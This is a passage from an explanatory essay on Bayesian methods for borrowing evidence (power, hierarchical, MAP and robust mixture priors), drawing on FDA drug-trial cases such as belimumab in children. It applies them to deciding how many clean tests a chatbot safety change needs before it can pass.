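Staged software tests don't have this property, because a failure in a test usually harms nobody. If each test costs c and a wrong choice causes extra harm H in each of N future encounters, the total expected cost is

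c × n + N × H × e(n)

The best number of tests now depends on how large N × H is compared with c. Ten future encounters with $100 million of harm each justify as much testing as a million encounters with $1,000 of harm each. Colton's argument therefore gives no reason to accept weak evidence when a rare situation is very harmful and developers can stage it.

If developers can't stage the situation, they may have to decide with the evidence they have. Changing the system is then better than keeping the baseline if

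P(change is worse) × N × harm of wrongly changing < P(change is better) × N × harm of wrongly keeping the baseline

The number of future encounters scales the expected harm of changing the behaviour and of keeping the baseline equally, so it doesn't affect which option is better. If wrongly changing would be 99 times as harmful as wrongly keeping the baseline, the developer should make the change only if the probability that it is worse is below 1%, whether there will be ten encounters or ten million. Weak evidence can be enough when the baseline is itself very dangerous, as with a fatal disease that has no treatment, but a small number of encounters doesn't justify accepting weak evidence.

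Medicine also has more opportunity to correct a mistake. The FDA can require developers to keep collecting safety data after approval, and can act if problems appear. Monitoring of this kind is less reassuring if the first failure could be a catastrophe.

### Testing two versions of a model

A developer can give the same case to two versions of a model, each starting from the same saved state. Nothing carries over from one run to the other, so the test needs no washout or random order. The exception is an agent that keeps notes or changes files, because testers have to restore its memory and files before each run. As in the earlier comparison of two versions, sharing cases helps most when both versions tend to fail on the same ones.

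Testers can also repeat each case as often as they like, but repetitions, like rewordings of one scenario, help only up to a point. Suppose they run both versions r times on each of k distinct cases drawn at random from the target situation. Let T be the variance of the true improvement from case to case, and V the variance of the measured improvement when testers repeat a single case. The standard error of the average improvement is

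√((T + V/r) / k)

More repetitions reduce only V/r, while more cases reduce the whole expression. The table uses invented values of 0.04 for T and 0.3 for V.

| Distinct cases | Runs of each case per version | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1 | 13 percentage points |
| 20 | 10 | 5.9 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | 4.5 points |
| 200 | 1 | 4.1 points |

Running 200 cases once each gives a more precise result than running 20 cases a thousand times each, and takes a hundredth as many runs. With paired testing, repeating a case takes very little effort, but it doesn't provide more distinct cases.

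Regression to the mean also affects software tests if developers choose cases because the baseline failed on them. Suppose the baseline fails at random on 10% of runs of any case, and a developer collects 100 cases where it failed. A new version with the same failure rate will fail on about ten of them, which looks like a 90% reduction in failures. The baseline would also fail on about ten if the developer ran it again. The comparison therefore needs fresh runs of both versions, even if the developer still has the baseline's original answers.

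The other trial designs vary in how useful they are for software.

| Design | Use in software testing |
| --- | --- |
| N-of-1 | Repeated runs of one case measure how each version handles it, but not how they handle others |
| Randomised withdrawal | Developers can switch a change off for a random share of real use, if the old version is safe enough |
| Early stopping | Works as in medicine, with rules fixed in advance |
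| Response-adaptive randomisation | Unnecessary for staged cases, but can limit harm when comparing versions in real use |
| snSMART | Rarely needed, because every version can take every case |
| External controls | Needed for comparisons with people, or when the old version can no longer run in the same conditions |
| Basket trial | Works for related situations, but the target situation may differ from the rest |

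The usual reasons for leaving out a control group mostly don't apply in staged tests, because running the old version costs little and deprives nobody of treatment. A developer who compares a new version only with old incident records is therefore using weaker evidence than necessary. Real use is different because the people who get the worse version bear the consequences.

The basket trial is the only one of these designs that adds evidence about the new version from outside the target situation, so it is the most relevant when developers have few distinct target cases and can't obtain more.

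## Borrowing evidence through hierarchical and informative priors

Suppose a developer changes how a chatbot responds to users with signs of mania. The changed system handles 20 independent test conversations of this kind without a failure. It failed in 10 of 1,000 conversations with users in other kinds of distress. The safety limit is a 5% failure rate. The 20 conversations are direct evidence about the target situation, and the 1,000 come from a source situation.

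The developer starts with a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Each failure adds one to the first number and each success adds one to the second. If a source case counts for a tenth of a target case, the source data add one failure and 99 successes.

| Weight of a source case | Posterior | 95% upper bound | Below the 5% limit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
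| 0 | Beta(1, 21) | 13% | No |
| 0.1 | Beta(2, 120) | 3.9% | Yes |
| 1 (fully pooled) | Beta(11, 1011) | 1.7% | Yes |

The data are the same in every row, so the verdict depends entirely on the weight. It changes at a weight of about 0.06.

Even a weight of 0.1 makes the source data worth 100 target cases, five times as many as the developer has. Statisticians call those 100 cases the effective sample size of the prior. With that weight, the bound would be 4.6% even without any target tests. The 20 clean tests decide the outcome only if the weight is between about 0.06 and 0.09. In its draft guidance on Bayesian methods, the FDA similarly warns that in trials with children, adult results used without discounting can meet the usual criteria for success on their own and overwhelm whatever the children's trial finds.

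### Exchangeability

Full pooling assumes that the failure rate is the same in both situations. Most borrowing methods make a weaker assumption, called exchangeability. Situations are exchangeable if, before seeing the data, the developer has no reason to expect a higher failure rate in one than in another. The FDA describes a way to check this, which is to imagine being shown the failure rates without labels. The rates should not help anyone guess which situation each one came from.

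Situations are exchangeable if the developer had no good reason beforehand to expect any one of them to have a higher failure rate than another. Their actual rates can still differ widely, so five exchangeable situations could have failure rates from 0.1% to 30%. Two situations with rates of 1% and 1.2% are not exchangeable if the developer had good reason to expect the second to be harder. Exchangeability allows the developer to treat the rates as draws from one distribution and then estimate its width from the data.

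A known difference between trials can undermine the assumption. Cizauskas, Strimenopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing and Synthetic Control Methods*, combined the control groups of six eczema trials in children. In the two trials that tested a drug on its own, 8% and 6% of the control group improved by the required amount. In the four that combined a drug with steroid creams, between 19% and 35% did, presumably because the control groups used the creams too. Anyone who knew which trials used the creams could have guessed which would have the low rates.

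When developers know about such a difference, they can include it in the model and assume exchangeability only for what remains. *Dynamic borrowing from historical controls via the synthetic prior with covariates* (Schwartz, Ji and Wang, 2024) does this with a regression that predicts a new trial's response rate from features such as its patients' average age. For a chatbot, the features might include the length of the conversation or the user's language. Developers often single out the target situation because they expect it to be harder, so it needs particular care.

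### The hierarchical model and shrinkage

A hierarchical model turns exchangeability into a calculation. In the normal version, each situation j has a true value θⱼ, and the test gives an estimate yⱼ with standard error sⱼ:

yⱼ ~ N(θⱼ, sⱼ²)

θⱼ ~ N(μ, τ²)

N(μ, τ²) is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ². The first line describes measurement error, and the second describes real differences between situations. The most important number is τ, the spread of the true values.

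Suppose for now that μ and τ are known. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior for θ in one situation is proportional to

exp(−(y − θ)²/2s²) × exp(−(θ − μ)²/2τ²)

This is again a normal curve, and its peak is where the two pulls on θ balance:

(y − θ)/s² = (θ − μ)/τ²

Solving for θ gives the estimate

θ = (1 − B) × y + B × μ, where B = s²/(s² + τ²)

B is the shrinkage factor, the share of the estimate that comes from the shared mean instead of the situation's own data. B is close to 1 when the situations hardly differ, because τ is then small, and close to 0 when they differ a lot. B also grows when a situation has few cases, because s is then large.

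The earlier basket trial had ten patients for each of five diseases, and the average response rate was 33%. Suppose only one of the ten patients with one disease responds. The standard error of a response rate from ten patients is about 15 percentage points.

| Spread τ between diseases | Shrinkage factor B | Estimated response in that disease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 0.9 | 31% |
| 15 points | 0.5 | 22% |
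| 30 points | 0.2 | 15% |

If the drug really does little for that disease, the first row is badly wrong, and a small value of τ caused the error.

### What the spread does to the chatbot's bound

Failure rates near zero don't follow a normal curve, so statisticians usually apply the model to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Ten failures in 1,000 give log-odds of −4.6 with a standard error s₁ of 0.32. The target and the source can each differ from the shared mean, with variance τ² in each case. If nothing else is known about μ, the source data therefore give the target's log-odds a normal prior centred on −4.6, with variance

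s₁² + 2τ²

As Zhang, Zhang and Roychoudhury (2026), in *On regional treatment effect assessment using robust MAP priors*, explain, this is equivalent to giving each source case the weight

λ = 1/(1 + 2τ²/s₁²)

The table applies this to the chatbot. The last column combines the prior with the 20 clean tests, using the exact probability of no failures.

| Spread τ | Weight λ | Source data worth | 95% upper bound |
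| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 cases | 1.6% |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 447 cases | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 168 cases | 2.8% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 48 cases | 4.0% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 12 cases | 4.2% |

More source data can't make up for a large spread. With τ at 0.5, even a million source cases with the same failure rate would be worth at most about 200 target cases, because reducing s₁ doesn't reduce 2τ².

In the last row, the source data are worth only 12 cases, yet the bound is far below the 13% that a flat prior gives, and the change passes. It passes at every value of τ because the bound never rises above about 4.3%. Even when the normal prior is wide on the log-odds scale, it still favours low failure rates. It is centred on a rate of 1%, and with τ at 2 it gives a 72% prior probability that the rate is below 5%, compared with 5% under the flat prior. The FDA cautions that a prior meant to be uninformative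 can be unintentionally informative when the quantity is transformed to another scale. Developers should therefore check the prior probability of meeting the safety limit as well as the effective sample size.

### Why a few sources can't determine the spread

In practice τ is unknown, and the number of source situations limits how precisely a developer can estimate it. Suppose a developer knows the exact log-odds of failure in three exchangeable situations, and these values have a standard deviation of S. The 95% confidence interval for τ still runs from 0.52 S to 6.3 S. With four situations it runs from 0.57 S to 3.7 S, and with 20 from 0.76 S to 1.5 S. More cases within each situation would not narrow these intervals, and measurement error in real source data widens them.

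The weight depends on τ², so a twelvefold uncertainty about τ can cover everything from substantial borrowing to almost none. The posterior for τ then mostly reflects the developer's prior. With a single source, the source data contain no information about τ, and 20 target cases add very little.

Statisticians disagree about which prior to use for τ. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, showed that a popular "noninformative" family, the inverse-gamma, can cause serious problems. He suggested a uniform prior on τ, or a half-t distribution when there are few groups. *Generalized fiducial inference for normal linear mixed models* (2012) reports that he advised using the uniform prior with at least five groups, and that it doesn't produce a valid posterior with fewer than three. *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models*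 (2021) describes another option, a uniform prior on the shrinkage factor. *Designing translational animal experiments by Bayesian MAP approaches* (2023) recommends half-normal or half-t priors when there are few studies, and notes that the half-normal gives less weight to extreme values of τ.

For the chatbot, the weight of a source case depends heavily on the scale of the prior for τ. Cizauskas and colleagues used a half-normal prior with a scale of 1. Its median is 0.67, and at that value of τ a source case has a weight of almost exactly 0.1. With a scale of 0.5, the weight at the median would be 0.31, and with a scale of 2 it would be 0.03. All three scales could look reasonable, and the 1,020 conversations provide hardly any basis for choosing between them.

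### Power and commensurate priors

The power prior is the simplest way to discount source data, and it produced the first table. It raises the likelihood of the source data to a power λ between 0 and 1:

prior(p) ∝ starting prior(p) × [likelihood of source data given p]^λ

For the chatbot, this gives Beta(1 + 10λ, 1 + 990λ), so the source data count as 1,000λ cases. The FDA calls this static discounting because λ stays the same regardless of the target data. If the chatbot failed five of its 20 target tests, a power prior with λ = 0.1 would still add 99 successes and one failure.

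In a variant called the normalised power prior, λ is unknown and has its own prior. The model can then borrow less when the two sets of data disagree, but the developer must choose that prior. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023) compared two choices on data from adults and children with lupus. A prior designed to meet an optimality criterion led to more borrowing than a uniform one and gave a more precise result from the same patients.

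The commensurate prior models the difference between target and source directly:

θ_target ~ N(θ_source, σ²)

Here σ is the expected size of the drift, the true difference between the target and the source. The developer usually gives σ its own prior, so the model can borrow less when the target and source data differ. Zhang and colleagues point out that with one source, this model is equivalent to the hierarchical model with σ² = 2τ². With several sources, the standard version makes the strong assumption that they all have the same true value.

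In *Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Extrapolation of Treatment Effects*, Fauvel, Tanniou and colleagues (2025) compared many borrowing methods in simulations based on real trials of six drugs. Commensurate priors with well-chosen parameters offered the best balance between precision and protection against drift, but no method was best on every measure, and borrowing generally raised the rate of false passes.

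### Meta-analytic-predictive priors

With several sources, developers can use the hierarchical model to predict the target before testing it. This prediction is the meta-analytic-predictive prior, or MAP prior:

prior(θ_target) = average of N(μ, τ²) over the posterior for μ and τ given the source data

If there are J sources, each with standard error s, and τ is known, the prior's variance is

τ² + (τ² + s²)/J

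Adding sources shrinks the second term, which is the uncertainty about the shared mean, but not the first, because the target is a new draw from the distribution.

This can discount the data heavily. Cizauskas and colleagues had 535 children in the six eczema control groups, but their MAP prior was equivalent to only 8.9 patients, or about one for every 60 children. That discount was appropriate because response rates ranged from 6% to 35%, though some of that spread presumably came from the steroid creams. A developer planning a trial with creams could limit the prior to the four matching trials, which had more consistent results and would probably support more borrowing. But with only four sources, the prior on τ would have much more influence.

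### Letting a situation opt out

MAP priors can keep borrowing too much when the target turns out to be different. In 2014, Heinz Schmidli and colleagues proposed a robust version that mixes the MAP prior with a vague one:

prior(θ_target) = w × MAP prior + (1 − w) × vague prior

The weight w is the prior probability that the source data are relevant to the target. Bayes' theorem updates w according to how well each part of the prior predicted the target data, so the amount of borrowing depends on the results. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that 0.5 may be a reasonable default in some settings. With that weight, the eczema prior carried as much information as 3.3 patients instead of 8.9.

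For the chatbot, suppose the vague part is the flat prior and, for simplicity, the other part counts the source data in full. The table starts from w = 0.5.

| Failures in 20 target cases | Updated weight on the source data |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 94% |
| 1 | 79% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 3% |

This improves on a fixed discount because three failures are enough to remove almost all of the source's influence. With no failures, the upper bound is 1.9%. The change meets the 5% limit if w is at least about 0.26.

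However, the rise from 50% to 94% after 20 clean tests is only weak evidence that the failure rate is close to 1%. The probability of 20 clean tests is 80% under the source data but only 4.8% under the flat prior, which implies an average failure rate of 50%. The tests are therefore strong evidence against the flat prior, but a system that fails 5% of the time would also have a 36% chance of passing all 20. The update compares the source data only with the alternative that the developer wrote down, and a very vague alternative is likely to fit the results worse.

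In the robust MAP prior, only the target can opt out. A model called EXNEX, short for "exchangeable–nonexchangeable", which Beat Neuenschwander and colleagues introduced in 2016, gives every situation this option:

θⱼ ~ πⱼ × N(μ, τ²) + (1 − πⱼ) × N(mⱼ, vⱼ)

With probability πⱼ, situation j belongs to the shared distribution. Otherwise it has its own prior, with mean mⱼ and variance vⱼ, and borrows nothing from the other situations. This also protects borrowing among those other situations. In an ordinary hierarchical model, one unusual situation increases the estimate of τ and so reduces that borrowing.

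Even when a model allows a group to opt out of sharing evidence, it takes data from that group to show that it doesn't belong with the others. Suppose four diseases in a basket trial have established a shared response rate of 40%, and the fifth starts with a 50% chance of sharing that rate and a flat prior on its own rate if it doesn't. If one of its ten patients improves, the chance that it shares the 40% rate falls only to 31%. If none improves, it falls to 6%.

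### Belimumab for childhood lupus

In 2019, the FDA used a robust mixture prior to help decide whether belimumab, a drug for the autoimmune disease lupus, works in children. The drug was already approved for adults. Fauvel and colleagues report a pooled odds ratio of 1.62 (95% confidence interval 1.27 to 2.05) for the two main adult trials, which had 1,125 patients. This means that the odds of improving were 62% higher with the drug than with a placebo.

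US law required a trial in children, but the disease is so rare in childhood that the company could enrol only 93, even after relaxing the entry criteria. One child in the placebo group lacked a starting measurement, which left 92 for the main analysis. According to FDA's *Multi-disciplinary Review and Evaluation*, 28 of 53 children improved on belimumab and 17 of 39 on placebo. The odds ratio was about 1.5, close to the adult result, but the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to more than 3, so the trial alone could not show that the drug worked.

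The FDA asked the company to reanalyse the result with a mixture prior for the logarithm of the odds ratio, where zero means no effect:

(1 − a) × N(0, 8.27) + a × N(0.48, 0.015)

The first, sceptical part is centred on no effect, and its variance is so large that it carries only as much information as one child in each group. The second part is the adult result (0.48 is the logarithm of 1.62). Comparing the two variances shows that the adult part carries as much information as about 1,100 children, 12 times as many as the trial had. The company repeated the analysis for values of a from 0 to 1.

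| Weight a on the adult data | 95% interval for the log odds ratio | Probability that the drug helps children |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.46 to 1.18 | 81% |
| 0.25 | −0.23 to 0.95 | 94% |
| 0.50 | −0.01 to 0.78 | 97% |
| 0.55 | 0.04 to 0.76 | 98% |
| 1 | 0.24 to 0.70 | over 99% |

The usual threshold is 97.5%, and the analysis reached it when a was at least 0.55. Reviewers concluded that a 55% prior probability that the adult data applied to children was reasonable. *LEADER 3D*, a later FDA case study for drug developers, explains that they did so because the disease takes a similar course in adults and children, the drug reached similar levels in the blood, and the trials measured improvement in the same way. The FDA approved the drug for children in April 2019.

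Reporting the weight at which the conclusion changes is good practice, because readers can compare it with their own judgement. But a starting weight of 55% on the adult data leads to more borrowing than the figure suggests, because the children's results raise it to about 89%. The sceptical part of the prior is so vague that almost any plausible result favours the adult part. Even if the trial had found no difference between belimumab and the placebo, the weight would have risen to about 82%, and the analysis would have given a 91% probability that the drug works in children. The weight would have fallen below 55% only if the odds ratio in children had been below about 0.68, with the drug group clearly doing worse.

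The FDA also requested the analysis after the trial had ended. *Application of Bayesian Statistics to Support Approval of Intravenous Belimumab in Children* (Pottackal, Travis and colleagues, 2019), a summary by FDA staff, acknowledges that it was post hoc, and *LEADER 3D* advises developers to plan such analyses in advance. Seeing which weights lead to approval can easily influence which weight someone chooses as acceptable.

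The approval still seems reasonable, because other direct evidence from the children also favoured the drug. Severe flares occurred in 12 of 53 children on belimumab and 17 of 40 on the placebo, and the confidence interval for that difference excluded zero. The similar blood levels were an independent reason to expect similar responses. To justify a weight of 0.55, the chatbot's developer would likewise need evidence beyond the failure counts, such as experiments showing that the same internal process produces its answers to users with mania and users in other kinds of distress.

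## How borrowing raises the chance of passing an unsafe change

In the chatbot example, the developer has 20 clean tests of the target situation, 10 failures in 1,000 source cases and a safety limit of 5%. If each source case counts for a tenth of a target case, the change passes if all 20 tests are clean and is rejected if one fails. A system with a true failure rate of 5% breaks the limit but has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of passing. A system that fails 10% of the time has a 12% chance.

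Without borrowing, a developer who starts from the flat prior needs 58 clean cases, and a system that fails 5% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing. Borrowing reduces the requirement to 20 cases but makes a false pass about seven times as likely. It also makes good systems more likely to pass. One that fails 1% of the time has an 82% chance of passing with 20 cases, compared with 56% with 58.

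The false-pass rate rises very quickly with the weight of the source data.

| Weight of a source case | Failures allowed in 20 tests | Passes if it really fails 5% | Passes if it really fails 10% | Passes if it really fails 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Cannot pass | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 36% | 12% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 98% | 87% | 41% |
| 1 | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the borrowed cases get full weight, the change passes even if it fails all 20 target tests, because 30 failures in 1,020 cases still give an upper bound of about 4%. Few developers would defend that. But a weight of 0.2 also lets through nearly every system that fails 5% of the time, even though it sounds cautious.

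### Why borrowing can't reduce both kinds of error

A test can wrongly pass an unsafe change (a false pass) or wrongly reject a safe one. Its power is the chance that it passes a safe change. A uniformly most powerful test has the highest power of all tests with the same limit on the chance of a false pass, whatever the safe system's true failure rate. Such tests exist for many simple problems, including comparing a failure rate with a fixed limit. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) showed that when a uniformly most powerful test exists, borrowing can't increase power without also raising the chance of a false pass.

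They argue that the source data are already fixed when the target tests begin, so they can only affect which target results count as a pass. Every borrowing method, however complicated, therefore amounts to a list of target results that lead to approval, and anyone could write down the same list without having seen the source data. The most powerful test uses the best possible list for its false-pass rate, so borrowing can't produce a more powerful test at the same rate.

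For the chatbot, the only result on the list is no failures in 20 tests. A developer who ignored the source data and asked for 64% confidence instead of 95% would approve exactly the same changes. If the developer insists on a 5% false-pass rate, the best rule for 20 tests is to approve a change with no failures at random, with a probability of 14%. This rule would pass a system with a 1% failure rate only 11% of the time.

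Kopp-Schneider and her co-authors illustrated the result with a planned trial of a drug in 40 children. The drug is of no interest if it helps only 20% of the children, and in an earlier trial it had helped 12 of 40 adults. They applied several borrowing methods with the usual requirement of a 95% posterior probability that the drug helps more than 20% of children. The table gives the number of children who must respond under each method and the resulting error rates.

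| Method | Responders needed | False positives if the drug helps 20% | Power if the drug helps 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No borrowing | 13 | 4.3% | 42% |
| Power prior with weight 0.5, robust mixture or hierarchical model | 12 | 8.8% | 56% |
| Power prior with weight estimated from the data | 11 | 16% | 69% |

Bringing false positives back below 5% meant raising the required posterior probability to between 97% and 99%, depending on the method. Every method then needed 13 responders again, so borrowing no longer added any power.

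There are some exceptions, but they offer little help:

- If the source data were also still to be collected, and came from the same distribution as the target data, pooling would increase power. The two data sets would then really be one trial.
- Some borrowing rules do worse than ignoring the source. In an artificial example, the method borrowed only if the response rate in children exactly matched the adult rate of 30%. With false positives held below 5%, it declared success for 12 responders or for 16 and more, but not for 13.
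- Some problems have no uniformly most powerful test, such as testing for a difference in either direction. Borrowing can then gain power in some cases, but only with a test that is less likely to detect certain real effects than to raise a false alarm.

Trials that borrow only for the control group are more complicated. The software equivalent is to run both versions on new target cases and add old records of the baseline. *Bayesian borrowing in clinical trial test decisions* (Kopp-Schneider, 2025), a set of slides for an EMA workshop, describes a "sweet spot" where the old and new controls nearly agree, and borrowing increases power without increasing false positives. But researchers don't know beforehand whether they are in it. In the slides' example, the test without borrowing had 78% power and a 2.5% false-positive rate. With borrowing, the false-positive rate could reach 4.7%, and an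 ordinary test that allowed 4.7% would have had 86% power. Borrowing for the control group typically gives slightly less power than an ordinary test that allows the same maximum false-positive rate.

The planners of TIGRIS, a sepsis trial, openly accept the higher false-positive rate that comes with their favourable prior. They write in *Bayesian methods* that critics might ask them to require a 99% probability of benefit instead of 95%, but that this would cancel the power they gain from the prior. They argue that objecting to the extra false positives amounts to objecting to any use of a favourable prior.

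### Better estimates, but not better tests

Realistic trials simulated by Fauvel and colleagues closely followed this theory. They compared 14 ways of analysing a trial, including no borrowing and full pooling. In one setting with 47 patients per group, pooling raised the chance of success from 11% to 60%. But in four of the six case studies, methods that borrowed everything gave a positive result for a useless drug 77% to 100% of the time.

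They then compared each method with an ordinary test of the target data that was allowed the same false-positive rate. Power differed by less than one percentage point in 93.6% of comparisons. The largest gain was 11 points, and it depended on knowing how often patients in the control group would improve. If that rate could differ from the assumed one by up to five points, the gain fell to at most 1.7 points. Losses could be much larger, up to 28 points for a method that pools the source and target data unless a test finds that they differ.

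Borrowing doesn't always increase false positives. In a case study on botox, the adult evidence was barely convincing, and the researchers simulated a small, noisy trial in children. Giving the adult data a quarter of full weight lowered the false-positive rate from 3.0% to 0.8%, because it pulled lucky results towards a modest effect. *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) notes that a pessimistic prior similarly lowers both false positives and power. But developers who borrow to pass with fewer tests will usually have favourable source data.

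Borrowing has a clearer benefit for estimation. The table shows the mean squared error (the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth) with borrowing, divided by the same error without borrowing. Values below 1 are improvements. Each value is a median over many simulated designs.

| Method | Target effect same as source | Half the source effect | No effect in target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
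| Full pooling | 0.08 | 0.72 | 2.66 |
| Robust mixture prior | 0.27 | 0.76 | 1.35 |
| Commensurate prior | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

For most methods, borrowing improved the estimate as long as the drift was less than about 1.5 standard errors of the target estimate. Fauvel and colleagues point out that the target trial alone "can hardly detect" a drift that small.

A better estimate can still lead to the wrong decision about safety. Suppose the chatbot fails 5% of the time in the target situation. The raw failure rate from 20 tests will typically be off by about 4.9 percentage points, while the source's rate of 1% is off by four. The source gives the better estimate by this measure, but relying on it would make an unsafe system appear well within the limit.

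### Why dynamic borrowing helps least when cases are few

Dynamic borrowing protects against false passes only if the target data differ from the source data, and with 20 cases an unsafe system often produces no visible difference. The robust mixture prior for the chatbot gives the source almost no weight after three failures, but this hardly affects the decision, because a single failure is enough to reject the change. The change passes only if all 20 tests are clean, as with a fixed weight of 0.1, so the false-pass rate at a true failure rate of 5% is again 36%. Any starting weight between about 0.26 and 0.78 in the mixture prior gives the same rule.

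Twenty clean tests are only weak evidence that the target is like the source. They have an 82% chance of occurring if the failure rate is 1%, as in the source, and a 36% chance if it is 5%, so they favour the source's rate by only 2.3 to 1. A developer who started with even odds between the two rates would still have a 30% probability that the system fails 5% of the time. Getting that probability below 5% would take 72 clean cases, more than the 58 needed to pass without borrowing. When the drift that matters is this small, checking for it can take more target data than borrowing was supposed to save.

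The simulations show the same weakness in larger trials. In the botox case study, with 117 patients per group, the robust mixture prior borrowed the equivalent of 134 patients per group when the drug worked equally well in children and adults, and still borrowed the equivalent of 74 per group when it did nothing for children. These are medians over the settings Fauvel and colleagues tried.

Boris Freidlin and Edward Korn had reached a similar conclusion about basket trials in 2013. They simulated early cancer trials in which a hierarchical model used the results to set how much information the patient groups shared. The model worked poorly because the outcomes contained too little information to show whether sharing was appropriate. In the earlier example, a single response among ten patients likewise left a 31% chance that the fifth disease shared the others' 40% response rate. Freidlin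 and Korn thought simple pooling could be useful when there was a strong scientific reason to expect similar responses, though that reason would have to come from outside the trial.

The overview *Bayesian Methods for Information Borrowing in Basket Trials* recommends using simulations to set success criteria that keep error rates acceptable. This can limit false positives in the simulated scenarios, but it doesn't give the model more information about which groups are alike.

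Developers also have to decide how vague the alternative to the source should be. Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2026), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, studied this choice for robust mixture priors. Let d be the observed difference between the target and the source, and v its expected spread if the source is relevant. Let R be how many times wider a spread the vague part of the prior predicts. When the vague part is very wide, the odds that the source is relevant are approximately

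odds after the data = odds before × R × exp(−d²/2v²)

A vaguer alternative spreads its predictions over many results that are unlikely to occur, which makes R larger and favours the source. If the two start at even odds, the alternative gets most of the weight only when the data differ from the source by more than 2.1 times v for an R of 10, or 3.7 times v for an R of 1,000. With an almost infinitely wide alternative, the method kept borrowing at every drift the researchers examined, an effect known as Lindley's paradox.

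The usual remedy is a vague part that carries as much information as one patient. In trials that borrow for the control group, Ratta and colleagues found that this method still borrows enough at moderate drift to increase false positives. They also found that at extreme drift it drops the source, but the vague part itself then biases the result, and the false-positive rate can approach 100%. They recommend a very wide vague part together with a much lower starting weight on the source. In the formula, raising R from 10 to 1,000 has no effect at a given difference if the developer also divides the starting odds by 100. A starting weight of 50% is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also specifies the vague part.

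### Average and worst-case error

Many Bayesian statisticians think the false-pass rates above are the wrong measure. The 36% figure is calculated for a system that fails exactly 5% of the time, without accounting for how likely that is. If the source data are given a weight of 0.1, the probability that the failure rate is 5% or more is only 3.6% before any target tests. If that prior is right, about 1% of such changes are both unsafe and approved, and 98.5% of approved changes are safe. A developer deciding whether to release an approved change would probably care more about the 98.5% than the 36%.

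In 2025, Nicky Best and colleagues proposed averaging the error rate over a design prior, which describes the values that researchers consider plausible when planning a trial. If α(t) is the false-positive rate when the unknown quantity is t, and Π(t) is the design prior, the average is

∫ α(t) Π(t) dt

An error rate of 100% at some value of t then hardly matters if that value is very unlikely.

In *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation"*, Friede and Röver (2026) go further and object to calculations that hold the true value and the source data fixed while only the new data vary. If the source and target share one true value, the source data depend on it too. If the shared failure rate were 5%, the chance of seeing ten or fewer failures in the chatbot's 1,000 source cases would be less than one in a billion. So a target failure rate of 5% combined with these source data is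 a case in which the two situations differ, and a model that assumes they are the same is wrong.

Friede and Röver argue that statisticians who worry about such a difference should model it instead of changing the threshold for success. For example, they could give the source its own true value and state how far it may be from the target's. Bayesian probabilities are then correct on average over the prior, though they may be wrong for any particular true value.

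They were replying to *Principled Type I Error Rate Inflation in Two-Arm Clinical Trial Designs* (Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues, 2025), which proposed a compromise. Researchers running a trial state in advance the highest false-positive rate they will accept. The method uses the full Bayesian analysis as long as it stays within that limit, and a stricter threshold otherwise. A variant also returns gradually to the ordinary test as the new and old controls diverge. Calderazzo and colleagues accept that a high error rate matters little where the prior probability is low and the consequences of an error aren't too serious, but add that it matters more if the design prior is wrong.

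The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much to trust the prior. The table shows the probability that the chatbot breaks the 5% limit under four priors.

| What the developer believes beforehand | Unsafe before testing | Unsafe after 20 clean tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source data count for a tenth | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Failure rate is 1% or 10%, equally likely | 50% | 13% |
| Failure rate is 1% or 5%, equally likely | 50% | 30% |
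| Every failure rate equally likely | 95% | 34% |

An average error rate is useful if the developer has a good reason for the prior, such as a record of how often similar changes turned out to be unsafe in new situations. It is much less reassuring if the borrowed evidence and the average both depend on the same unverified judgement. The chatbot's developer has only one source situation, so they can't use it to estimate how much failure rates vary between situations. Adding that variation to the model, as Friede and Röver suggest, makes the developer's assumption about it explicit but doesn't provide evidence for it.

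The worst-case rate doesn't depend on this judgement, so it is reasonable to report it next to the average. A developer could also set a limit on it, as in the compromise. If the source data justify accepting a false-pass rate of 10% instead of 5%, the chatbot needs 45 clean cases instead of 59. This saves far fewer cases than going down to 20, but everyone can see how much extra risk the developer has accepted.

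### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2026 allows both approaches. Conventional drug trials limit the rate of false positives to 2.5%. The draft says Bayesian trials may be held to the same limit when they use Bayesian methods to run a complex adaptive design, or when the prior contains no outside information. If the FDA agrees, trials that borrow evidence can instead rely on the posterior probability that the drug works. The threshold can depend on the harm from approving a useless drug and from rejecting an effective one.

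For trials without the usual limit, the draft suggests measures such as the share of positive conclusions that are correct. Under the draft, companies should distinguish the analysis prior, which they use to interpret the results, from the design priors, which they use to judge the trial beforehand, and should try several plausible design priors, including pessimistic ones. For the chatbot, this would mean publishing a table like the last one.

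The draft also asks companies to justify the prior itself. They should explain why a trial without borrowing isn't feasible, look at all the relevant evidence, including unfavourable results, and say which sources they left out and why. They should fix the rules for choosing sources before searching for them, which makes it harder to pick only the favourable ones. Even if a company is excused from the 2.5% limit, it should simulate what happens when the target data conflict with the prior, including when the drug has no effect in the target population. After the trial, companies should report how the conclusion changes with different amounts of borrowing.

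In draft guidance, the FDA advises against using the false-positive rate to measure how much a trial borrows, for two reasons. First, it makes little sense to judge a prior that expects an effect by assuming that there is none. Second, dynamic methods borrow less when the observed effect is close to zero, which limits any increase in false positives. The second reason is weak for very small trials, where an unsafe system can easily produce the same clean results as a safe one. The FDA itself notes that results depend more on the prior when the sample is small.

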